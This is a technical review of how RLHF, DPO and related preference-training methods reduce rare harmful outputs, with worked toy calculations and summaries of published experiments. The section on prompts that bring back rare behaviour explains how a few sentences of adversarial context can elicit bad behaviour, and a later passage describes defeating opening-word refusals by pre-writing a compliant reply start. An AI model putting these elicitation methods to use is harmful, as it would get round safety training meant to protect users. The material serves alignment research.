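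Driving a response's probability towards zero is an advantage over RLHF when the response is harmful, because RLHF's optimum always leaves some probability of harm. But DPO does the same to harmless responses that happen to lose. Azar and colleagues simulated 1,000 possible responses that were all equally good, with a uniform reference model and 1,000 comparisons labelled at random. The right policy was to leave the probabilities unchanged, but DPO concentrated on a few responses that had happened to win. At low values of the KL coefficient, it pushed some that had happened to lose to probabilities as low as e^−57. Raising the coefficient did little to stop it. The simulation gave every response its own parameter, whereas in a language model, evidence about one response also affects similar ones. It therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in real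 training.

Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error:

loss = (m − 1/(2τ))²

In IPO, τ takes the place of β. With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5, and training does not push the margin beyond that even if every label agrees. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one safe and one harmful, which the reference model gives equally often, and raters always prefer the safe one. DPO tends towards 100% safe responses at any β, while IPO's optimum is 99.3% safe at τ = 0.1 and only 62% safe at τ = 1.

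So IPO gives developers back their control over the distance from the reference model, but it also limits how far training lowers the harmful response's probability relative to the safe one. Its squared error penalises margins above the target as well as below it. If training on other pairs had already raised this pair's margin to 20, IPO would push it back towards 5, making the harmful response more likely relative to the safe one. IPO doesn't solve underdetermination either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not how far each response moves from its own reference probability.

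### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues showed that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Azar and colleagues later proved that this holds even if they don't, provided that some finite set of scores fits the labels best. Every set of scores has a corresponding optimal policy, and the DPO loss of that policy equals the reward-model loss of those scores. So the best-fitting scores correspond to the policy with the lowest DPO loss.

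The result assumes that both methods use the same comparisons, reference model and β, that each finds its optimum, and that the policy is flexible enough to represent that optimum. The best-fitting scores are finite only if there is some disagreement in the comparisons. For example, if a prompt has two responses, each must win at least once. The comparisons must also link all the responses. If raters compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the loss determines the ratio of probabilities within each pair but not how probability is divided between the pairs.

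Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence needs a further condition, on the reference model. Let δ₀ be log π₀(chosen) − log π₀(rejected), which is negative when the reference model favours the rejected response, and let Δr be the true reward gap. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies

δ₀ > −Δr/β

When a pair violates this condition, RLHF's optimal policy no longer favours the chosen response, whereas DPO, they argue, keeps trying to raise it.

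The jailbroken prompt from the discussion of RLHF is such a case. The reference model answers it harmfully 99% of the time, the reward gap is 2 and β = 0.5. Its δ₀ is about −4.6, below the threshold of −4, and RLHF's optimal policy still answers harmfully 64% of the time.

DPO's effect depends on the labels. If they match the reward gap, so that 88 of every 100 favour the refusal and 12 favour the harmful answer, the two groups push the margin in opposite directions and balance at a margin of 4. The policy then answers harmfully 64% of the time, exactly as under RLHF, even though the pair violates the condition. If all 100 labels favour the refusal, there is no balance point, so the margin keeps growing past 4.6, where the two answers are equally likely.

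The methods differ in this example because the labels are unanimous, which is the problem Azar and colleagues raised, and not because of the reference model. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds for any reference model. Their proof that the equivalence fails uses a loss in which the chosen response always wins. With such labels, a larger margin always reduces the loss. The theorem is therefore too strong as stated, because the same proof would also separate DPO from RLHF on pairs that *satisfy* the condition.

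Their argument does hold in a narrower form. A policy can reduce its DPO loss while still preferring the harmful response, and the shrinking gradient weight can stop it from reversing that preference. If δ₀ is −50 and β is 0.1, the policy becomes equally likely to give either response only when the margin reaches 50, where the weight is 0.007. Training therefore slows down most on the pairs where the reference model most strongly preferred the harmful response.

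Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of general chat preferences to estimate how often pairs violate their condition. With β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs did. But the average Δr/β was only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap that small means raters would prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time, so the scores were probably not on that scale. If so, the 45.5% is little more than the share of pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected response the higher total probability, which often happens because the rejected response is shorter.

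They also tested DPO with deliberately bad reference models, made by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. On the remaining data, they compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which keeps the weight high for longer. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat quality, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, against 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. With an ordinary reference model, DPO had scored 25.1% and CPO 26.6%. This suggests that a bad reference model hurts DPO more than CPO, but a different AI judge graded the runs with bad reference models, and none of these scores measures harmfulness.

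### What the pairs leave out

DPO's loss contains no term for a response that appears in no pair. Azar and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three responses, of which raters compare only the first two. They work the example for IPO, but it carries over to DPO, whose loss also depends only on the ratio between the compared responses. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, β = 1, and the labels imply a reward gap of 2 between a safe response and a harmful one. The safe response should then be about 7.4 times as likely as the harmful one. These two policies both achieve that, and have the same loss:

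| | Safe, compared | Harmful, compared | Third response, never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| Policy B | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

If the third response is also harmful, policy B gives a harmful response more than 99% of the time and still has the lowest possible loss. How the network generalises, not the loss, determines which policy the training produces.

RLHF has a partial safeguard against this, because the reward model scores responses sampled from the policy during training. If the policy gave the third response 99% of the time, the reward model would score that response repeatedly. This helps only if the reward model gives the harmful response a low score. DPO with a fixed dataset has no equivalent check during training.

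DPO also doesn't measure how bad a response is in absolute terms. Suppose the reference model refuses a request for a poison recipe 90% of the time, gives a vague recipe 5% of the time and gives a precise one 5% of the time. In the dataset's only pair for this prompt, a rater chose the vague recipe over the precise one. If DPO reaches a margin of 4 and the refusal rate doesn't change, the vague recipe rises to 9.8% and the precise one falls to 0.2%. The answers are less dangerous on average, but the harmful-output rate is still 10%. The pair contains no information that a refusal would have been better than either recipe.

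A reward model trained on that pair alone would have no more information. But if it had learned from other prompts that refusals are preferred to recipes, it could score both recipes below a refusal, and RLHF would then push down the probability of whichever recipe the policy sampled. In DPO, the policy itself would have to generalise that preference to this prompt, while the gradient from this pair pushes the probability of the vague recipe up.

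DPO has the same limitation with differences in severity because, as Lambert notes, it gives every preference pair equal weight. A pair that compares a refusal with a mild insult and one that compares a refusal with instructions for a nerve agent both start with a weight of 0.5, and both weights shrink in the same way as the margin grows.

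## Theory: what happens to both signals as harmful outputs become rare

### Counting the negative examples

Suppose a policy responds harmfully once in 10,000 samples, and an RLHF run uses batches of 4,096 samples. A batch contains 0.41 harmful samples on average. The probability that a batch contains none is (1 − 0.0001)^4096, or 66%, so about two batches in three provide no direct penalty for harm. At a rate of one in a million, about one batch in 245 contains a harmful sample.

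Developers who sample their own DPO pairs face the same scarcity. If they draw two responses for each of 60,000 prompts, about 12 of the 120,000 responses will be harmful. These will almost always come from different prompts, so about 12 pairs will contain one harmful and one safe response, and nearly all the others will compare two safe ones. Collecting 1,000 mixed pairs this way would take about five million prompts.

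These figures assume that every prompt has the same rate. If one prompt in 10,000 produces a harmful response every time and the rest never do, the 60,000 prompts still yield about 12 harmful responses, but they form six both-unsafe pairs and no mixed pairs.

### How fast RLHF learns from rare samples

A toy case shows how much this scarcity slows training. The policy has one prompt and two possible responses, one safe and one harmful. Each response has an adjustable number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of the harmful response is

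p = e^(z_harm) / (e^(z_harm) + e^(z_safe))

The safe response earns Δ more reward than the harmful one, and there is no KL penalty. The average reward is therefore the safe response's reward minus Δp. Its slope is −Δp(1 − p) with respect to z_harm and +Δp(1 − p) with respect to z_safe, so gradient ascent changes the difference z_harm − z_safe at a rate of −2Δp(1 − p). A small change in that difference changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

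dp/dt = −2Δp²(1 − p)²

Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. One factor of p reflects how rarely the policy samples the harmful response. The other comes from the softmax, because a given change in the logits changes a small probability by a proportionally small amount.

When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to 1, and the solution is approximately 1/p = 1/p₀ + 2Δt, where p₀ is the starting probability. Once p is far below p₀, p is roughly 1/(2Δt), so reducing p by another factor of ten takes about ten times as much total training.

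Safe samples have an advantage of only Δp. When p is one in 10,000, they contribute one ten-thousandth of the expected push on the logits, and harmful samples contribute the rest.

A KL penalty slows the decline further, because it weakens the pressure to reduce p as p falls. In the earlier example with a reward gap of 2, a starting probability of 1% and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gave 0.00002 harmful responses per million. In the toy case, p would fall that far only when t reached at least 12 billion, compared with about 2,500 for p to reach one in 10,000. At such settings, slow learning limits how far RLHF reduces harmful responses long before p gets near the optimal policy's level.

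*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result for any finite number of responses, each with its own logit. The shortfall in average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, with a matching lower bound for learning rates of up to 1. In the toy case the shortfall is Δp, or about 1/(2t). The proof uses the exact gradient, which averages over every possible sample, so larger batches would reduce the noise but not change the 1/t rate.

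A policy's initial probabilities can greatly affect how quickly it learns. Mei and colleagues simulated three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94% respectively, it was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from an inferior response.

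They also found that an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference model, makes convergence exponential. This has limited benefit for rare harm because the guaranteed speed is proportional to the smallest probability that the policy gives any response, and the optimum still gives every response some probability.

The 1/t guarantee holds for problems with many starting states, which correspond to prompts, only if training visits every one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) restates the result with the same condition. If prompts share no parameters, a prompt that never appears in training contributes no gradient, so the model's responses to it never change.

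### Vanishing gradients

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extended part of this analysis to neural networks. It proved that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. If the policy's responses to a prompt nearly all earn the same reward, the prompt contributes almost nothing to training, whatever that reward is. The result also covers PPO.

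With rewards of +1 for the safe response and −1 for the harmful one, the standard deviation of the reward in the toy case is 2√(p(1 − p)), or 0.02 when p is 0.01%. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gradient. When p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the limit falls by a factor of about 4.6, while the gradient in the toy case falls by a factor of about 100.

Razin and colleagues studied the opposite of rare harm, the case in which *good* responses are rare. They tested two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets and found many prompts with low and nearly uniform rewards in three of them. On one, which asks questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised fine-tuning came first. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding an entropy bonus did not help. Adam, the standard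 optimiser, did not solve the problem either, because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute little compared with the others.

To rule out poor sampling as the cause, they also trained small classifiers with few enough possible outputs to compute exact gradients. Learning was still extremely slow on inputs where the starting model gave the correct label almost no probability.

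When they measured how common the problem was, they excluded prompts whose average reward was already above 0.9, because a small gradient does little damage to average performance on those prompts. A prompt with one harmful response in 10,000 has an average reward of 0.9998 on the same scale, so their measure would exclude it, even though a single harmful response can do serious damage.

The toy equation gives the same speed for p and 1 − p, so a prompt that elicits harm 99.99% of the time starts improving as slowly as a prompt that does so 0.01% of the time improves further. Finding a prompt on which the policy always fails makes training easy only if the developer also supplies a safe response, through supervised fine-tuning or as the chosen response in a DPO pair, because RLHF alone has almost nothing to reinforce.

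### What the toy case leaves out

The toy case's largest omission is generalisation between prompts. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for it. When training updates the policy on a response y to a prompt x, the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by approximately

learning rate × K × A(x, y)

A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the two responses' log-probability gradients, which measures how much they depend on the same parameters. If K is positive, penalising a harmful response to one prompt also makes the other response less likely. If a policy still writes phishing emails about banks in 1% of its samples, penalising those may be enough to suppress phishing emails about charities, which it writes in one sample per million. But once it rarely writes either, few harmful samples remain to generalise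 from, and the slowdown should return.

K can also be negative. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on mathematics and found that learning to solve some problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. First-attempt accuracy rose, but after about 300 training steps the models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than they had before training. The experiment did not cover harmful responses, so it shows only that generalisation can work against the aim of training.

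The toy case also leaves out the details of particular algorithms. GRPO, for example, gives a lone harmful response in a group of G an advantage of −√(G − 1), whatever the reward gap. For a group of 16, that is −3.9, which makes learning about twice as fast as a gap of 2 would. The larger advantage doesn't change how many groups contain a harmful response, so the 1/t decline remains once p is well below 1/G.

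The toy equation is therefore a baseline to compare with measurements. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to avoid swear words and saw its swearing fall quickly at first, then much more slowly.

### DPO in the same toy case

Suppose a DPO dataset contains the toy prompt's two responses as a pair, with the safe one always labelled chosen. The softmax denominator is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the margin, which equals the change in z_safe − z_harm since training began. The DPO gradient then gives

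dm/dt = 2β × σ(−βm)

The right-hand side depends on the margin m but not on p, so a harmful response with a probability of one in a million gets the same initial push on its logit as one with a probability of one half. While the margin is small, p falls roughly exponentially, so each tenfold cut takes a similar amount of training. The table shows the training time t needed for p to fall from 50% to each level, with Δ = 2 for RLHF and β = 0.1 for DPO.

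| Harmful probability | RLHF, no KL penalty | DPO, pair in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 | 52 |
| 0.1% | 253 | 84 |
| 0.01% | 2,504 | 122 |
| 0.001% | 25,006 | 166 |
| 0.0001% | 250,007 | 218 |

The two columns are for different objectives, and developers choose different learning rates for each, so only the growth within each column is informative. DPO's times grow slowly because its weight shrinks as the margin widens.

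If harmful pairs make up a small share of the dataset, such as 12 of 60,000, DPO trains on them just as rarely. But that share stays fixed throughout training, whereas in RLHF the share of harmful samples shrinks as the policy improves.

If the harmful response is absent from the data, DPO's gradient with respect to its logit is zero. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) states a stronger result, that a gradient step leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. That can't hold exactly under a softmax, because changing any logit affects every probability. Lowering the logit of a clumsy but safe response can therefore make an absent harmful one more likely, as in RLHF.

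In a real model, training on one response can also change the probabilities of similar responses. Kim and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single pair and found that the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one rose noticeably, while the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed. DPO could similarly suppress a harmful response that is absent from the training data but resembles a rejected one, though its loss doesn't guarantee this.

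### A reward model that has rarely seen the harm

The toy RLHF calculation assumes that the reward model scores the harmful response correctly. If the preference data contain few examples of a harm, the reward model may score it incorrectly, and the error will barely affect the usual measures of accuracy.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, and its true reward is 2 below that of a safe one. If the reward model overrates the harmful response by 2 and is otherwise perfect, its average squared error on the reference model's samples is only 0.0004, but RLHF no longer penalises the harm. If it overrates the response by 10, the average squared error is still only 0.01, but the harmful response now scores 8 higher than the safe one. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of harm by e^16, or about 8.9 million, and responds harmfully 99.9% of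 the time.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly makes training extremely slow if its scores for the policy's responses vary too little. In the toy case, a gap of 0.2 instead of 2 would make every cut take ten times as long. They also showed that a reward model that works well for one language model can have this problem with another, and supported the theory with experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

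### Coverage: which responses the data can vouch for

*Coverage* theory asks how well a dataset represents the responses that a trained policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to compare DPO with RLHF when the preference pairs come from the reference model. They define *global coverage* as the condition that, for every possible policy π and every response y,

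π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ C

If no policy is more than C times as likely as the reference model to give any response y, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C, because for each y some policy always gives it. DPO's shortfall from the best policy is then provably at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of DPO's implicit reward on the reference model's responses.

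Without global coverage, DPO can fail completely. In one counterexample, there are three possible responses, and the reference model never produces the third. Suppose the implicit rewards of the other two are each 0.05 too low, a seemingly small error. With β = 0.1, their combined probability falls to e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The remaining 39% goes to the third response, which is absent from the data, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

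A softmax language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, so this failure can't strictly occur. But C must be at least one divided by the probability of the least likely response. For long texts, that makes C so large that the guarantee for DPO is useless.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues need to assume that the ratio is bounded only for policies near the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference model is at most 2R/β. RLHF can enforce this limit because it uses the policy's own samples to estimate the divergence, while DPO evaluates the policy only on the responses in its dataset.

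This weaker condition helps less with moderately rare harm. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20. A policy that always gives a response with probability one in 10,000 under the reference model has a divergence of 9.2, which is within the limit, so the bound on the ratio must be at least 10,000. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 would then require a typical reward error below 0.00001. Both guarantees also concern average reward, which is nearly the same whether one response in 10,000 is harmful or one in a million.

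Generalisation can make up for missing coverage. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and collected comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and RLHF still raised its probability. In a second simulation without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, even though their rewards could have been arbitrarily bad.

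"The Importance of Online Data" proposes HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled samples. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 51%. It still did worse than online RLHF, which the paper takes as a sign that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage. The paper also acknowledges that HyPO may not address toxic outputs.

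### Can a prompt bring back what training made rare?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a behaviour rare doesn't make a model safe against someone who chooses the prompt. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. Their theorem requires two further conditions. P_bad must behave badly on average after *every* prompt, and it must remain *distinguishable* from P_good: however much text P_bad has already written, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence must on average exceed some fixed d. (They call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

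Under these conditions, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P_bad, to within a tolerance ε. Its length in sentences is at most about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

The proof works like Bayesian updating. Each sentence typical of P_bad multiplies the odds that the text comes from P_bad by about e^d. With d = 5 and ε = 0.1, an attacker needs a three-sentence prompt when α is one in 10,000. Reducing α by another factor of 10,000 raises the length to only five sentences. If RLHF lowers α in proportion to 1/t, as in the toy case, each tenfold increase in training adds less than half a sentence to the required prompt.

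Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They fine-tuned a copy to express disagreeable views, then gave the original model prompts written by the copy. After roughly three sentences, the original began to behave like the copy. A system prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimate of d was about five times larger for the RLHF-trained model than for the pretrained one, which led them to conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

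The theorem requires a component of the model's distribution that behaves badly after every prompt, so it doesn't prove that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be elicited. A softmax gives every text some probability, but an occasional harmful sentence that the model then retracts doesn't form such a component. The theorem's conditions may fail if training teaches a model to recover however much harmful text precedes its reply. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the true components are inaccessible and that their fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in.

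Their main experiments also concerned attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. A prompt full of hostile opinions is easy to write. An attacker might need to supply much of the dangerous text first to elicit weapon instructions this way, although the theorem doesn't rule out a shorter or less explicit prompt. The theorem also covers only the model, so a separate filter on prompts or responses could still block the attack.

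## Training comparisons: RLHF, DPO, and training with and without negative examples

RLHF and DPO learn from different responses during training, even where they share an optimum. Several groups have measured how much this matters by training the same model on the same preference data with both methods. Others have trained without negative examples, or with only negative examples, to find out what those examples contribute.

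### PPO and DPO on the same data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, ran the comparison most relevant to harmful outputs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and then trained it with PPO or DPO on more than 30,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project. If both responses in a pair were safe, the more helpful one counted as chosen; otherwise, the safer one did.

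In the table, the safety rate is the share of responses that Dai and colleagues' evaluation model classified as safe. Helpfulness is a reward-model score relative to Beaver, the model that Dai and colleagues released.

| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
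| The same, without both-unsafe pairs | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, without both-unsafe or both-safe pairs | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The starting model gave unsafe responses 58.4% of the time on the test prompts. If the training prompts were similar, more than half of PPO's early samples were harmful, so it had plenty of negative examples to learn from. Its 99.5% result therefore gives little idea of how PPO performs when harmful samples are rare.

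Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor result to a mismatch between the model and the data. The model had learned to write Alpaca-style answers, but the preference pairs contained responses from elsewhere, so DPO was training mostly on text the model would seldom have written. In their toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23, even though that response was missing from the data.

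To reduce the mismatch, they first fine-tuned the model on the safe responses in the preference data, then used the result as both the starting point and the reference model. DPO's safety rate rose by 16 points, to 71.8%. Part of that gain probably came from the fine-tuning, since imitating safe responses makes a model safer. The paper's main results list a supervised Llama 2 model with a safety rate of 52.1%, which is probably this fine-tuned model. If so, DPO added about 20 points when it started from the matched model and 14 when it started from the mismatched one. The extra fine-tuning raised PPO's safety rate by only 0.1 points, although it made the responses more helpful.

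Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe improved both safety and helpfulness. The gain in helpfulness is harder to explain than the gain in safety. One possibility is that the less harmful of two harmful answers is often the vaguer one, so training on these pairs had made the model vaguer.

Removing the both-safe pairs as well raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by more than five points. In this dataset, only the both-safe pairs used the helpfulness labels. Every remaining pair favoured a safe response over an unsafe one, so nothing in the data discouraged safe but useless answers. Kumar and colleagues, who also trained only on mixed pairs, would face the same trade-off on data labelled this way.

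For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues used the model fine-tuned on safe responses to generate new ones, which a learned reward model labelled. They trained on the resulting pairs and repeated the process, each time with the newest model as the reference. The first round started from the same model as the run that reached 71.8%, so the rise to 86.7% came from the new pairs and labels.

Iterative DPO likely caught up with PPO for two reasons. The rejected responses were now ones the model itself tended to write, so the penalty applied to its current behaviour. Each new reference model also reset every margin to zero, which returned the weight on each pair to its initial 0.5. Iterative DPO used the model's own samples and a reward model, which are most of what distinguishes RLHF from standard DPO.

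Its helpfulness score was more than four points lower than PPO's. After the second round, only 0.3% of responses to the test prompts were unsafe. At that rate, generating two responses for each of 30,000 prompts would produce about 180 unsafe ones. The average harmfulness score still fell from −8.83 to −11.07 over the last two rounds, so training was mostly making already safe responses score as safer.

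The ranking of the top methods also changes with the base model. With the older Llama 1, iterative DPO reached 100.0%, PPO 98.6% and ordinary DPO 93.1%. Differences of about a point mean little here, because Dai and colleagues' cost model misclassified about one response in seven in their own later rounds.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference between the methods. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 that had already had extensive supervised fine-tuning. For each of five datasets, capped at 60,908 examples, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO. They trained PPO's reward model on the same data as the DPO model, and PPO generated its samples from the same prompts. Their safety score averages two benchmarks: ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text about minority groups, and XSTest, which tests for both unsafe answers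 and needless refusals.

| Training data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

PPO leads DPO by an average of 2.3 points. But without the dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from two chatbots, DPO leads by an average of 0.2 points.

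Training on Chatbot Arena data made the model less safe with both methods. The model started with a safety score of 91.8, and PPO lowered it less than DPO did. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Chatbot Arena volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. DPO seems to have learned the volunteers' preferences more thoroughly, because its model also did slightly better than PPO's on truthfulness and on following instructions. On this evidence, PPO offered some protection against bad labels, but the choice of data mattered far more. With DPO, training on HH-RLHF instead of Chatbot Arena raised the safety score by 26 points.

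The models' different starting points could explain why the two studies disagree. Xu and colleagues' model was unsafe more than half the time and had to change a lot, while Tülu 2 already scored near the top of both benchmarks. Neither benchmark includes jailbreaks, so a safety score of 92 or 93 doesn't show how the models would respond to them. Outside safety, PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but lower by 2.5 on truthfulness.

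Later comparisons mostly support the view that fresh samples matter more than the choice of loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO on fixed data with GRPO and with versions of DPO that regularly drew new samples. On mathematics and instruction following, the versions with new samples performed about as well as GRPO, and all did much better than DPO on fixed data. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' results for iterative DPO, though the tasks in the 2025 study did not concern safety.

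One recent pair of results, however, favours ordinary DPO over an online version. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with both in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* Ordinary DPO's answers beat the supervised model's 72.1% of the time on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, compared with 62.1% for online DPO. But the online run was a single experiment with a learning rate a hundred times lower, and ordinary DPO's fixed dataset contained answers from stronger models. The researchers ran the online version to study how training proceeds, not to compare the two versions' performance.

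### How far a DPO baseline depends on its set-up

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO's safety rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.8% with the same base model and source of preference data. Changing the base model can affect the safety rate almost as much.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained two models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, using the safer response in each pair as the preferred one. They tested the models on AdvBench's 500 harmful requests and judged the answers with the classifier Llama Guard 3. The model based on Mistral 7B answered safely 45.2% of the time, and the one based on Llama 3 8B 78.3%. The base models are similar in size and had been through supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. Part of the gap may have existed before DPO.

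The paper proposes POET, which cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before applying the DPO loss. With POET, safety rates rose to 82.1% for Mistral and 87.3% for Llama, which reduced the gap between them from 33 points to 5. The gain over DPO was 37 points for Mistral and 9 for Llama, so a paper that tested only one of them would have reported a very different benefit depending on which it chose.

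POET probably works because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word onward, while DPO's margin adds up changes in log-probability over every token. Suppose the refusal is 50 tokens long and the harmful answer is 300. If training lowers the probability of each of the harmful answer's last 250 tokens by 8%, the margin reaches about 21 and, at β = 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.11. The policy could still start the harmful answer as often as before. POET cuts both responses to 50 tokens, so DPO can widen the margin only by changing the probabilities of those tokens.

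Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that cutting responses can remove the important difference between them when it comes late. In one test on general chat data, the cut reversed the ranking of about 6% of pairs, and POET lowered the model's chat score by 2.8 points. For safety, the risky case is a response that opens with a warning and then gives dangerous instructions. If the other response is short, the cut removes the instructions, and DPO penalises only the harmless warning.

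Relying on the opening words is also a weakness because some systems let users write the start of the model's reply. If an attacker writes a compliant opening, a model that has learned to refuse only in its first sentence may continue it. AdvBench's plain requests do not test for this.

### What a push against bad responses adds

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses is an alternative to DPO that uses the same dataset but ignores the rejected responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods with and without a *negative gradient*, its term for an update that explicitly lowers the probability of some responses.

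DPO also differs from supervised fine-tuning in using a reference model and in how it weights examples, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the negative gradient, the part of the update that lowers the probability of bad responses. A cleaner test used an artificial task in which each response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward is known. Best-of-N trained the model to imitate only the best of several sampled responses, and a second version added a negative gradient. The second version did much better and about matched IPO, which has a negative gradient built in.

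The benefit of a negative gradient was smaller when the reference model was already likely to give the best responses, and methods without one then came closer to IPO. Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained with rewards based on answer length. DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the reward was highest for very short answers, which the reference model rarely gave, but the two methods performed alike when it was highest for answers of average length.

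They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm and a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, both of which contain more realistic preference data. In both cases, DPO raised the answers' scores from a separate reward model far more than supervised fine-tuning did.

None of these tasks measured safety, but the results suggest that negative examples should help most when the reference model is unlikely to produce the best response. If a jailbreak makes the model refuse only rarely, for example, making harmful answers less likely should speed up learning. Once a model refuses nearly every time, a negative gradient can add little to the *average* reward. But one harmful response in 10,000 hardly changes that average, so the experiments don't show that a developer could leave out negative examples at that stage.

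Tajwar and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, without negative examples, made the rejected responses more likely too, on both datasets. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt and often share wording, so learning one can teach the model parts of the other. A developer who trains only on good answers to dangerous questions could therefore make some bad answers more likely.

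DPO separated the chosen and rejected responses better, though not always as intended. On UltraFeedback, whose pairs often contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, it made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On AlpacaFarm, it made both less likely, an instance of likelihood displacement. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for suitable pairs, adding a negative gradient widens the gap between the two. Their proof that it also makes the chosen response more likely further requires that raising the chosen response's probability does not, on average, raise the rejected one's too.

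They also found that negative gradients and fresh samples work well together. On the tasks where the best responses were improbable, a version of DPO trained on the policy's own samples did better than both ordinary DPO and on-policy reinforcement learning. Sampling gives the policy relevant responses to learn from, and the DPO loss then quickly separates the good ones from the bad.

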